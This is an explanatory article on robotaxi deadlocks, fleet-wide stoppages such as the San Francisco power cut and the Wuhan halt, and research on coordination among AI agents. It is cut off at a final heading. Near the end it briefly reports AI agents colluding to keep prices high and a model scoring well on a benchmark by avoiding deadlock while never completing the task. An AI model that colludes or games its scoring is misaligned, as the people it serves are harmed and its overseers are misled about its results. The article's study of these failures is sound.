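Two cars can deadlock on a dead-end street even if neither makes a mistake. If the first drives to the end to turn round while the second waits in the only open lane, the first can complete its turn but cannot get out past the second. The second car therefore has to wait further back, where the first can get past. In terms of the four conditions, the resource that only one car can hold is the whole stretch from that waiting point to the end of the street, and a car should not enter it until the other has left. A warehouse controller can apply this rule to an aisle with a closed end, but a car on a street can apply it only if it can tell that another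 car is inside and about to come back out.

Crash statistics do not show how often Waymos hit each other. Waymo reported over 1,400 crashes to the federal government between July 2021 and mid-November 2025, but the data did not distinguish crashes with other driverless cars from crashes with human-driven ones, according to California Insider.

### Fifty cars in an hour

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Atlanta, complained about streams of empty Waymos. One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven one morning. Nobody appears to have confirmed that number, but FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* describes videos of more than a dozen cars driving in, turning round at the end and leaving.

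The cars in those videos were not blocking each other. They all got out, and each would presumably have made the same pointless trip alone, as they had the same instructions. Waymo told FOX 5 that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand, and that it had worked with its "fleet partner" to address the routing behaviour. It did not explain why the cars had gone to that street.

In a similar earlier case, in San Francisco in 2021, Waymos kept turning round in a dead end on 15th Avenue. A spokesperson said at the time that signs on the next street restricted through traffic, so any car going that way had to make a U-turn. Each car was obeying the rules of the road, which don't limit how many cars may make the same turn.

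The Atlanta cars got stuck when a resident put a children's safety sign in the road to keep them out. The neighbour told WSB-TV that at one point eight Waymos were trying to turn around. At 50 cars an hour, one arrives every 72 seconds on average, so eight would build up in just under ten minutes if none could leave.

Those eight cars would have been deadlocked if the last one in the line was still trying to drive to the end of the street. It would have been waiting for the cars ahead to move, while they needed it to back up, and it would have had to give up on its route to end this loop. If the last car had started to reverse out, the others could have followed one by one, and the line would have slowly cleared. WSB-TV does not report how the eight got out.

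### Twenty-three cars behind a van

Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, describes a video in which a Tesla driver came across 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. The van was apparently double-parked, and Herger says a double solid line kept the Waymos from passing it. The evidence is one video, described in one blog post. Herger includes no comment from Waymo and doesn't say how long the cars waited.

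If the description is accurate, this was a queue with no circular waiting. Only the first car was waiting for the van, and each of the other 22 was waiting for the car ahead of it.

The incident seems inconsistent with what Waymo's Chris Ludwick told Bindley a year earlier. He gave almost exactly this situation as an example of conflicting rules that the company's cars could now resolve by crossing the line. Perhaps oncoming traffic never left a large enough gap, or the software treated this line or this van differently.

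As a queue grows, the cars in it also depend more on the first one to move. If each Waymo takes up 7 m of road, 23 of them form a queue about 160 m long. The first car needs perhaps 20 m of the oncoming lane to get round the van, which takes four seconds at 5 m/s. The last car would need more than half a minute in that lane to pass the whole queue, so it is right to stay put. An overcautious decision by the first car can therefore hold up 22 others that are behaving sensibly.

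It is odd that so many cars in a row belonged to one company. They may all have been heading for the same depot, as in the honking case. Or human drivers may have crossed the line and left while each Waymo that arrived stayed, so the queue gradually filled with Waymos. Herger does not mention whether other cars were in the queue.

Similar queues can form at depots without a van. KTVU reported in December 2025 that one Waymo had trouble getting into a garage in San Francisco's South of Market district, and that several Waymos temporarily stopped traffic in both directions. A local man, Guillermo Paletto, complained that people could get stuck there for 10 to 15 minutes.

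### What Waymo's cars share

Waymo's cars share a lot of information, but the kinds the company has described publicly are mostly useful over days or weeks, not in the few seconds when two cars meet.

Robotaxis in one fleet share software and experience. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KTVU that once engineers have patched a problem, they can immediately update every vehicle in the fleet. Waymo (2023), in *The Waymo Driver's Rapid Learning Curve*, says its driving system can "learn from road events across the entire fleet". A standoff on one street can therefore improve how all the cars behave later, but this does not mean that the two cars in the standoff can communicate with each other.

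Waymo's cars also pool some information about hazards. They use their cameras, radar and motion sensors to log every pothole they encounter, according to The Verge, and the company passes the data on to cities. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) describes this as a way to fill gaps in residents' reports. Potholes suit this kind of sharing because they last for weeks. A double-parked van may be gone in five minutes, so a report about it is useful only if it reaches other cars almost immediately.

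According to a Waymo help page, a car plans its route in advance from detailed maps and may adjust it when something unexpected happens on the road. If a situation is unclear, the car can contact a person. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) says the car does not rely solely on the answers it gets.

Waymo does not describe its cars sending each other their planned movements in any of these accounts. The company may have such a system that it has not publicised, but the incidents are some evidence that the cars did not use one effectively at the time. For example, two cars that shared their planned movements should not have touched on the dead-end street unless one of them miscalculated its own position. Ahmed Banafa, the outside expert whom California Insider interviewed, also thinks that each vehicle acts independently to stay safe.

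### Why one owner is not enough

Robotaxis with the same owner can be coordinated, but this does not happen automatically. A company can centrally decide which car picks up which passenger and where empty cars wait, yet leave each car to work out its own steering and braking, without setting the order in which cars pass through a narrow gap. Under this arrangement, a Waymo car has to predict another Waymo's movements as it would any other vehicle's.

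Robotaxis that run the same software can still block each other, and by the symmetry argument, sharing software can make the problem worse. The cars need something that differs between them and a shared rule for using it.

A fleet operator has an easy way to provide both, because it can number its cars and it knows where they are. A simple system could work like this:

1. A car that has been standing still for several seconds sends the company's computer the position of the vehicle it is waiting for.
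2. The computer checks whether that vehicle is one of its own and whether it has reported waiting for the first car.
3. If so, the computer picks one car to go first. It might choose the one with traffic behind it, since the other can reverse more easily, and use the cars' numbers to settle ties.
4. The other car holds still or backs up until the first has passed.

Each car would report which car it is waiting for, and these reports would supply the arrows of the wait-for graph. Cheng and colleagues' testing tool has to infer those arrows from how cars move. A half-second delay in a message hardly matters in a standoff that lasts minutes. The cars would also still use their own sensors to avoid collisions, so a wrong or missing message should delay them without making them less safe.

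Remote staff could also resolve a standoff, but only if someone considers all the cars involved together. If two cars ask for help and their requests go to different people, each of whom sees the scene from only one car, both people might advise waiting or both might advise going, and the cars could remain stuck.

This kind of system would have helped in only some of these incidents. It could have settled the narrow-street meeting, and probably the standoff at the Amazon van, where all four cars were Waymos. In Miami Beach it might have saved a few seconds. It could have prevented the contact on the dead-end street only if it had also controlled which cars entered, because the cars had already touched by the time they could have stopped and sent a request. It would not have cleared the blockage on Brannan Street, where the first car was waiting for a van that Waymo did not control.

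In the Brannan Street and Atlanta incidents, quick reports of blocked roads would have been more useful than an agreed order of passage. If the first Waymo to reach the sign on Battleview Drive had reported the street closed, and the company had rerouted the others within a minute, on average fewer than one more car would have driven in.

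## Fleet-wide stops with a shared cause

Robotaxis that run the same software can also stop together without encountering one another, because one event causes the same difficulty for all of them. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will badly underestimate how many remote assistants it needs for such a stop. Suppose that 800 robotaxis each need help 1% of the time. If their difficulties are unrelated, about eight cars need help at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in 10,000, so a company with 20 assistants would almost never fall behind. But if a single event causes all the difficulties, the same 1% can mean that no car needs help 99% of the time and all 800 need it the rest of the time. Twenty assistants would then be far too few, even though the average number of cars needing help is the same.

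### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days later, explains that the company's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

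Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. A car that has asked for confirmation stays where it is until someone answers. The city's own records are in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | First signals go dark; Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
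| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city's reports of trouble with driverless cars peak |

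Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set at about 4:54 p.m., so unlit signals may have become harder to recognise in the dark.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops instead of cars, and one car could stop several times.

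Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops may have had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic or another stationary vehicle in front, but it has not published how many. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

SFMTA found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one driverless car, and in seven incidents a Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle. SFMTA cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also thinks its records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work.

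### The queue for help

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog builds up. If 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 a minute come in, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 after 15 minutes. A new request then waits 300/40 = 7.5 minutes. In general, if requests arrive at a rate λ and staff can answer them at a rate μ, the wait after t minutes is

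W = (λ/μ − 1) · t

so in this example every two minutes of surge add a minute to the wait. The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests drop to 20 a minute, staff need another 15 minutes to catch up.

Waiting cars can also generate more requests. A robotaxi stuck behind another robotaxi may ask for help too, and an answer to it achieves nothing until the car in front moves. Suppose that, once answers are slow, each request leads to a quarter of another one on average. If the power cut itself causes r requests a minute, the total is

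r + r/4 + r/16 + … = r / (1 − 1/4)

With r = 36, the 20 assistants can keep up as long as they answer promptly, because no car waits long enough to block another. But if a brief surge creates a backlog, blocked cars add requests and the total rises to 48 a minute, more than the assistants can handle. The backlog then grows even though the power cut is causing no more requests than before, and it starts to shrink only when r falls below 30. Acting early therefore helps far more than taking the same action half an hour later. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

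Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, so a simple shortage of staff is not the obvious explanation. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place in the six hours before Waymo suspended its service, and every one had required an answer, the assistants would have received about 20 requests a minute. Ten assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have kept up. Either the requests came in a much sharper peak, or they took much longer to answer, or few of the assistants were free to deal with San Francisco, or blocked cars multiplied the requests. Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell which, and SFCTA reports that company representatives declined to tell a city hearing in March how many remote operators Waymo has for each car.

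The power cut also overloaded Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. The city's dispatchers called the line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

### How waiting cars come to block each other

At first, a car that has asked for confirmation is waiting only for a person in an office, so there is no loop of cars waiting for each other. But traffic builds up behind it. If two cars a minute arrive in its lane, 15 are in line after 7.5 minutes. At 7 m per car, the line is 105 m long, enough to fill a 100 m block and reach into the junction behind. If this happens on all four sides of a block, the result is gridlock, and the first car in each queue may get its answer and still have nowhere to go. Staff then have to find a car that can back up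 or leave by another route, because answering questions no longer clears the jam.

Robotaxis got in each other's way that evening, though it isn't known whether any loop closed completely. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He considered three explanations for the jams: the cars might have lost their wireless connection, they might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have had a poor system for handling more requests than its staff could answer. Waymo's account of a backlog supports the third explanation.

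Smith says that such a system has to assess requests, sort them by urgency, queue them, assign them to staff and reassign them when necessary. If it does this badly, delays can spiral beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. The order of the answers alone makes a large difference. Suppose one assistant has two requests that take 30 seconds each, one from a car with nobody behind it and one from a car with ten vehicles behind it. If the assistant answers the lone car first, the 12 vehicles wait a total of 11.5 minutes, compared with 6.5 minutes in the opposite order.

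Counting the vehicles behind each car is still not enough when robotaxis block one another. Smith points out that staff may need to free certain cars first, or several together, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. An assistant who sees only one car's request might let it enter a junction whose exit is full of robotaxis that are also waiting for staff to answer. The car would then be stuck in the junction and block the cross street too. To prevent this, the system would need the fleet's wait-for graph, so that staff could answer the cars at the exit first.

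At the March hearing, Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that when Waymos travel in a long line and the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the same hearing that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems. This addresses Smith's point about urgency, but it's unclear whether the system also accounts for which cars are blocking each other.

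### Should stopping in a live lane count as safe?

For four years, Smith has argued for a "floor" under the minimal risk condition, a minimum standard for what kind of stop qualifies. "Minimal risk condition" is a term from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of automated driving. At level 4, the system handles its own failures within the conditions it is designed for, while at level 3 it may rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car's level depends partly on what it does while it waits for remote assistance. It is properly level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but arguably level 3 if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

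Smith's comparison with a human driver largely answers the objection that a car sometimes has no better place to stop. If a car's steering fails, stopping in the lane may be the safest thing it can do, and a person whose steering failed would stop there too. But at a dark signal, a person would normally stop, wait for a turn and go, so a robotaxi that stands there for several minutes fails the test even though it has avoided a collision.

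Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, argue more broadly against treating a stop as safe. They say the minimal risk condition lowers the risk of a crash on the assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In one incident they collected, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets. In another, several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as their makers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. They acknowledge that their sample is small, so it shows how stopping can do harm but not how often it does.

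They propose making cars better at working with people, through hand signals, spoken instructions and remote guidance. Remote guidance was the bottleneck in the power cut, so more of it would help only if its capacity could grow with demand. Hand signals are more promising, because police officers were already directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, and a car that can follow an officer's signals doesn't need to wait for remote guidance. One gesture-recognition system that Tandon and colleagues review was right almost 97% of the time, but under controlled conditions. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo's cars still had trouble with this in November 2026, when the company's recall covered their handling of manually controlled intersections.

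### Letting cars go without an answer

Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request remote assistance. By January 2026 it had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company could now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

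The Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas went further at a federal safety forum that month, saying that the usual extra check had been counterproductive in the power cut, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*. She said that at some places and times, a car should rely on its own decision and proceed even if its request for help goes unanswered. It would still treat the junction as a four-way stop and yield to other traffic.

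This removes the cause of the backlog, but also a check on the car's mistakes. For example, glare might make a car mistake a working signal for a dark one and drive through a red light that a remote assistant would have noticed. If staff had been catching one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 crossings, about seven would go uncaught in 7,000 crossings without them. Waymo has not published the real rate. Its cars had little trouble in the first hours of the power cut, but staff were still answering promptly then, so those hours don't show how well the cars would do alone.

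Marking a region also creates a new shared cause. If the company draws the boundary wrongly or forgets to remove it when the power returns, every car inside gets the same wrong information. Cars that no longer request help still have to work out which goes first at a four-way stop, where robotaxis can end up yielding to each other.

The change is still probably an improvement in a large power cut. Long waits had already delayed an ambulance, and the cars were crossing most signals successfully. It is less clearly an improvement at a single failed signal, where staff can usually answer quickly and the check causes little delay.

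### Wuhan, Atlanta and the Fourth of July

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the streets of Wuhan. According to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026), some were on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Reuters (2026) reported the next day that local police blamed a "system failure". Almost four months later, neither Baidu nor the government had publicly given details of the cause (Bloomberg report in The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026).

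If the police were right, Wuhan is a purer case of a common-cause stop than San Francisco. The traffic lights were working and other vehicles could move, so the fault lay somewhere in Baidu's system. Each car would presumably have stopped even on an empty road, so neither more cooperative driving nor a rule about who goes first would have helped.

The blockage in Atlanta in April 2026 was much smaller. A video shows three Waymos at the stop line, one in each lane, under a broken traffic light that was flashing red. The Miami Herald's *Waymo brings traffic to a standstill in major American city* reports that they blocked all traffic in that direction. None of the three was in another's way, so this was not a deadlock. Waymo did not immediately comment, and it is unclear whether the cars were waiting for remote staff. If they were, the new arrangements for blackouts may not have applied, because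 this was one faulty signal and not a regional power cut.

The three Waymos need not have lined up by coincidence. Human drivers stop at a flashing red light and then go. If every Waymo stays stopped, each lane keeps moving until a Waymo reaches the front and blocks it. If one vehicle in 20 were a Waymo, an average of 19 human drivers would get through each lane before that happened. The lanes would become blocked one by one, each with a Waymo at the front.

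A crowd was the shared cause on July 4, 2026. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures. Some of its cars drove off when the traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while idling and had to be towed (The Next Web, *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*, 2026).

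The flat batteries prolonged the jam. A queued car can normally leave when the vehicle in front does, but a car without charge still blocks the road after the original cause has gone. If a stationary robotaxi uses 2 kW for its computers, sensors and cooling, one with 6 kWh left can wait for three hours. A tow truck then has to get through the same jam to reach it. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's employees and the authorities needed several hours to get in and clear the cars. Waymo could have moved cars out of the area while they still had enough charge, but more remote assistants could not have moved a car once its battery was flat.

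### What regulators now require

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026, after years of work that began before the power cut. Companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization". California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines this as a case where a driverless car has stopped in an active travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies must say how long the stop lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same maker were immobilised at once. The last item should help regulators identify stops with a shared cause.

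The definition would still have missed most of the long stops on 20 December, because the Waymo drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. At most about 60 of the 1,593 would count. A car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes while it waits for an answer, and then leaves, is not immobilised under this definition. The CPUC's separate measure does cover such cases, because it counts stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. But Waymo treats its regular reports on these stops as confidential, and released the December figures voluntarily. SFMTA has asked the CPUC to make such data public, since the city cannot plan for blocked streets without knowing where the blockages occur and how long they last.

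Other parts of the rules address the failures of that evening more directly:

- **Telephone calls.** Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have an overview of the car's situation.
- **Closed areas.** Officials can send an electronic order to keep out of an area, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to Transport Topics. Cars already stuck in a jam may be unable to comply. On 20 December, the city sent warnings about a fire at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and at 5:43 p.m. a Waymo was still blocking a street that firefighters needed.
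- **Penalties.** The DMV can now reduce a company's fleet, area or hours of operation, whereas its only formal options before were to suspend or revoke the permit. Police can issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation, but the notice carries no set penalty.

In November 2026, the DMV used its power to restrict a permit and barred Waymo from California's freeways. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it did so because cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, not because they had blocked roads.

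The rules cover preparation for large emergencies in less detail. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. After the Fourth of July, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds before deploying cars at major events. KQED reported that the United States has no federal law on driverless car safety, though Representative Kevin Mullin announced a bill in July on how the cars handle power cuts and other emergencies.

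China's government reacted faster and more broadly. In April it stopped issuing new robotaxi permits and told local governments to review safety (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The permit halt prevented companies from enlarging their fleets or entering new cities. The review ended in late June, and some cities then began to issue permits again. National rules were still in draft in July. While the cause of the Wuhan stoppage remains secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the review dealt with it or whether other companies' fleets have the same weakness.

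## What these cases show about cooperation among AI agents

Stuck robots and robotaxis interest people who study AI agents in general, because a whole group seems to fail although none of its members did anything wrong. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Each machine pursued an acceptable goal and obeyed its rules.
2. All of them would have preferred any way out to the stoppage.
3. The failure came from how their actions fitted together, not from one machine's defect.
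4. The same structure will recur among more capable AI agents in other settings.

If all four hold, somebody has to design how the agents deal with one another, as well as make each one safe and well-meaning.

### Who uses cars as an example

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Self-driving vehicles are one of their two opening examples. A car idling in a narrow parking lot might need to tell other cars that it is waiting for someone to pull out. A driver might make room for a car that has to cross several lanes, but only if that car can commit to moving on. Both scenes are imagined, and the paper uses them to illustrate the skills that cooperation requires, not to show that machines lack them.

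*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents want. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, their goals differ, and the outcome could have been better for some of them without being worse for the rest. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high. Two driverless cars on one road fall under miscoordination, because a collision would harm both far more than either could gain from risky overtaking.

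Hammond and colleagues also ran a small driving test with language models. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In simulations of a two-lane road, the two models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for two models without the special training. Each trained model followed its own rule, so this is a clear case of the third premise. But the test is artificial, since a carmaker would presumably load the rules of the country where the car drives. The failure also came from opposite conventions, whereas two Waymos that block each other presumably have the same ones.

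In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues include a test task in which two agents have to break a tie in a narrow tunnel. They say this problem has already occurred in deployed systems such as Waymo's. They expect that language models that fail such a task would fail similarly on the road if engineers used them to write driving policies.

### Acceptable goals and obeyed rules

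A robotaxi's goal of carrying passengers without hitting anything is uncontroversial, but the cars may not all have obeyed their rules. If the passenger's account from Austin is right, one of the Waymos there had turned into the wrong lane.

The goal in a vehicle's software may not match the company's goal. Many controllers treat safety as a hard limit and progress as a preference, and may give no weight to the people stuck behind. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that serves them, from "horizontal" coordination, between parties with interests of their own. If a car waits behind a parked van for half an hour because its software gives too little weight to delay, that is a vertical failure, and engineers could fix it by increasing the weight. When two identical cars meet in a narrow street, the same change makes both more likely to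 advance but gives neither more reason than the other to go first, so part of the problem remains even when both cars have the right goal.

### Would everyone have preferred a way out?

Within one fleet, the second premise is nearly always true. The company loses money while two of its cars block each other, and it hardly matters to the company which leaves first.

Cars from rival companies each gain a little by going first. Hammond and colleagues define a shared goal strictly, as identical preferences over outcomes, so two agents who want the same prize don't share a goal. By that standard, a standoff between a Waymo and a Tesla is a mild conflict rather than miscoordination. The difference matters because Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, while conflict may get worse.

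Dafoe and colleagues use the game of Chicken to model such cases. Two drivers head for each other, and each would rather go straight while the other swerves. In their version, both players score 1 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.5. Swerving is therefore a good result for both players if they both do it. But when two cars meet in a street with room for one, neither gets through if both wait, so they have more reason to reach an agreement than the players of Chicken do.

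The gain from going first is also small. Suppose that going second delays a car by ten seconds. Holding out is worthwhile only if the other car gives way within ten seconds, because after that even the winner has lost more time than it could have saved. In a ten-minute standoff, each car loses 60 times that amount. A company might accept such a loss if it taught a rival's cars to give way in future, and it would recover the lost time after 60 later meetings. But the rival's software would have to recognise the make of car and learn from the experience, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any company is trying this. The second premise therefore holds for long standoffs, even between rivals, but it is weaker for short ones, where holding out for a few seconds may be good driving.

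### One machine's fault or several

The third premise rules out most of the recorded incidents. In only three of the seven Waymo incidents compared earlier were the cars probably waiting for one another in a loop. The fleet-wide stops in San Francisco and Wuhan don't qualify either. Hammond and colleagues classify these separately as correlated failures, in which similarly built systems fail in the same way.

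Even where two cars did block each other, one car's mistake may have started it. Tandon and colleagues sort stopping incidents by the part of the driving system involved, such as planning or perception. They classify San Francisco's 2023 complaint, that robotaxis kept making unplanned stops in front of buses and streetcars, as a control and planning problem. Remedies they list, such as smoother motion planning and better choices of where to pull over, concern a single car. Improving turning, perception and routing would probably prevent many standoffs without changing how cars cooperate.

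This objection can explain why two cars met nose to nose after a wrong turn, but not why they are still there ten minutes later. If a human driver in either car would have ended the standoff in 20 seconds, then whoever made the first mistake, something was missing from how the cars dealt with each other.

The evidence that deadlock can arise from interaction between vehicles is stronger in simulation than on real streets. Cheng and colleagues gave their simulated cars perfect information about their surroundings, and the cars still deadlocked. *CoSafe* (2026), a system that monitors driverless cars for hazards as they drive, checks for deadlock and stalling separately. It treats deadlock as a hazard that arises from interaction, and looks for it by examining several vehicles together. Neither simulation nor monitoring software establishes whether deadlock is a common cause of real stoppages.

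### Language models at the philosophers' table

For the fourth premise, researchers have begun to give language models the same kinds of problem. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave five copies of a model the dining philosophers problem, with forks in place of chopsticks. At each step, a copy could take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it held, or wait. All five chose at the same moment in one version and took turns in the other. *DPBench* also included players that chose at random.

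| Player | Deadlocks, choosing together | Meals per step, choosing together | Deadlocks, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random choices | 13% | 0.30 | 0% |

Random players deadlocked least when everyone chose at the same time, as the symmetry argument predicts, since their choices differ by chance. But with only 20 or 30 runs per row, GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate could easily be as low. Three of the models also served more meals than the random players, so they were not simply worse at the task. Claude's deadlocks in the turn-taking version were different in that it chose to wait in about 36% of its moves, and the runs ended before everyone had eaten.

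The researchers used "deadlock" more broadly than the rest of this subject does. They counted a run as deadlocked as soon as every fork was taken and no philosopher held two, although any philosopher could have put a fork down at the next step. They also counted runs that reached the 30-step limit. A figure of 90% therefore means that Gemini's copies nearly always met one of these conditions, not that they could never have recovered.

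Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer:

- **A rule for who reaches where.** Even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Deadlocks fell from 90% to 0%.
- **Irregular timing.** The prompt told each copy to wait a turn or two sometimes before reaching. Deadlocks again fell to 0%.
- **Thinking about the others.** The prompt asked each copy to consider what its neighbours would do, and deadlocks fell to 5%.
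- **Talking.** One round of messages before each move hardly helped, with deadlocks in 87% of runs. Three rounds brought them down to 0%.

Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its intention and the others follow, but this requires one agent to announce first. In the single round of messages, which failed, all five copies sent their messages at once, so the messages could clash just as their actions did. With three rounds, the copies could read each other's plans and revise their own.

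Newer models also deadlocked in Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, where the philosophers took turns in an order that changed every round. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the rules, prompts and length of the game all differed. Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller model, deadlocked in only 17% of runs, but its philosophers never ate a meal. They still earned a high score because the scoring rewarded them for avoiding deadlock whether or not anyone ate.

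### What helps identical agents to differ

In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied two copies of a model that had to collect eight coloured balls in ten steps. A ball counted only if exactly one copy chose it. With randomness switched off, the copies got stuck in a livelock and never finished. They chose the same ball, noticed the clash, corrected themselves in the same way and clashed again. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help by itself, because the names didn't assign either copy a particular ball.

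Asking each copy to predict the other helped more, though the predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the copies had to separate. In the best method, each copy worked out from the scene how to divide the task, then used its name to find its own share. This raised the success rate across all the benchmark's scenes from 71.1% to 99.6%.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in about 53,000 single-round games without communication. They told each copy that the other player was the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and −1 is the worst possible result. In the go-or-yield game, 0 would be an average of 0.4 points per car, and 1 would be one car going while the other yields. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored well above 0 in nearly all the games,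 including Chicken. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions, but did well when the players had to choose the same one.

This is good evidence that identical agents can break a tie without talking. It doesn't refute the symmetry argument, because the copies played as Player 1 and Player 2. A capable model may be able to use those positions to break the tie, but two cars in a street don't have them.

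*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) shows one way to use the models' ability to match one another's choices. When simulated robots on a grid wanted the same destination, each robot's model had to name the robot that should get it, and the dispute ended if they all named the same one. For example, robot 1 might be three steps from the disputed destination and five from the alternative, while robot 2 is four steps from the first and eight from the second. Giving robot 2 the disputed destination lets both robots arrive within five steps, whereas giving it to robot 1 would take eight.

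With five of the seven models, the robots agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. The best model reached 99% and the weakest 61%. If the robots still disagreed after a second try, the system drew lots. The design turns a problem in which agents must act differently into one in which they must give the same answer, which identical models do well. It requires the robots to have names and the same table of distances. A fleet operator could easily supply these, but rival companies would have to agree to share them.

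### Does the problem shrink as agents improve?

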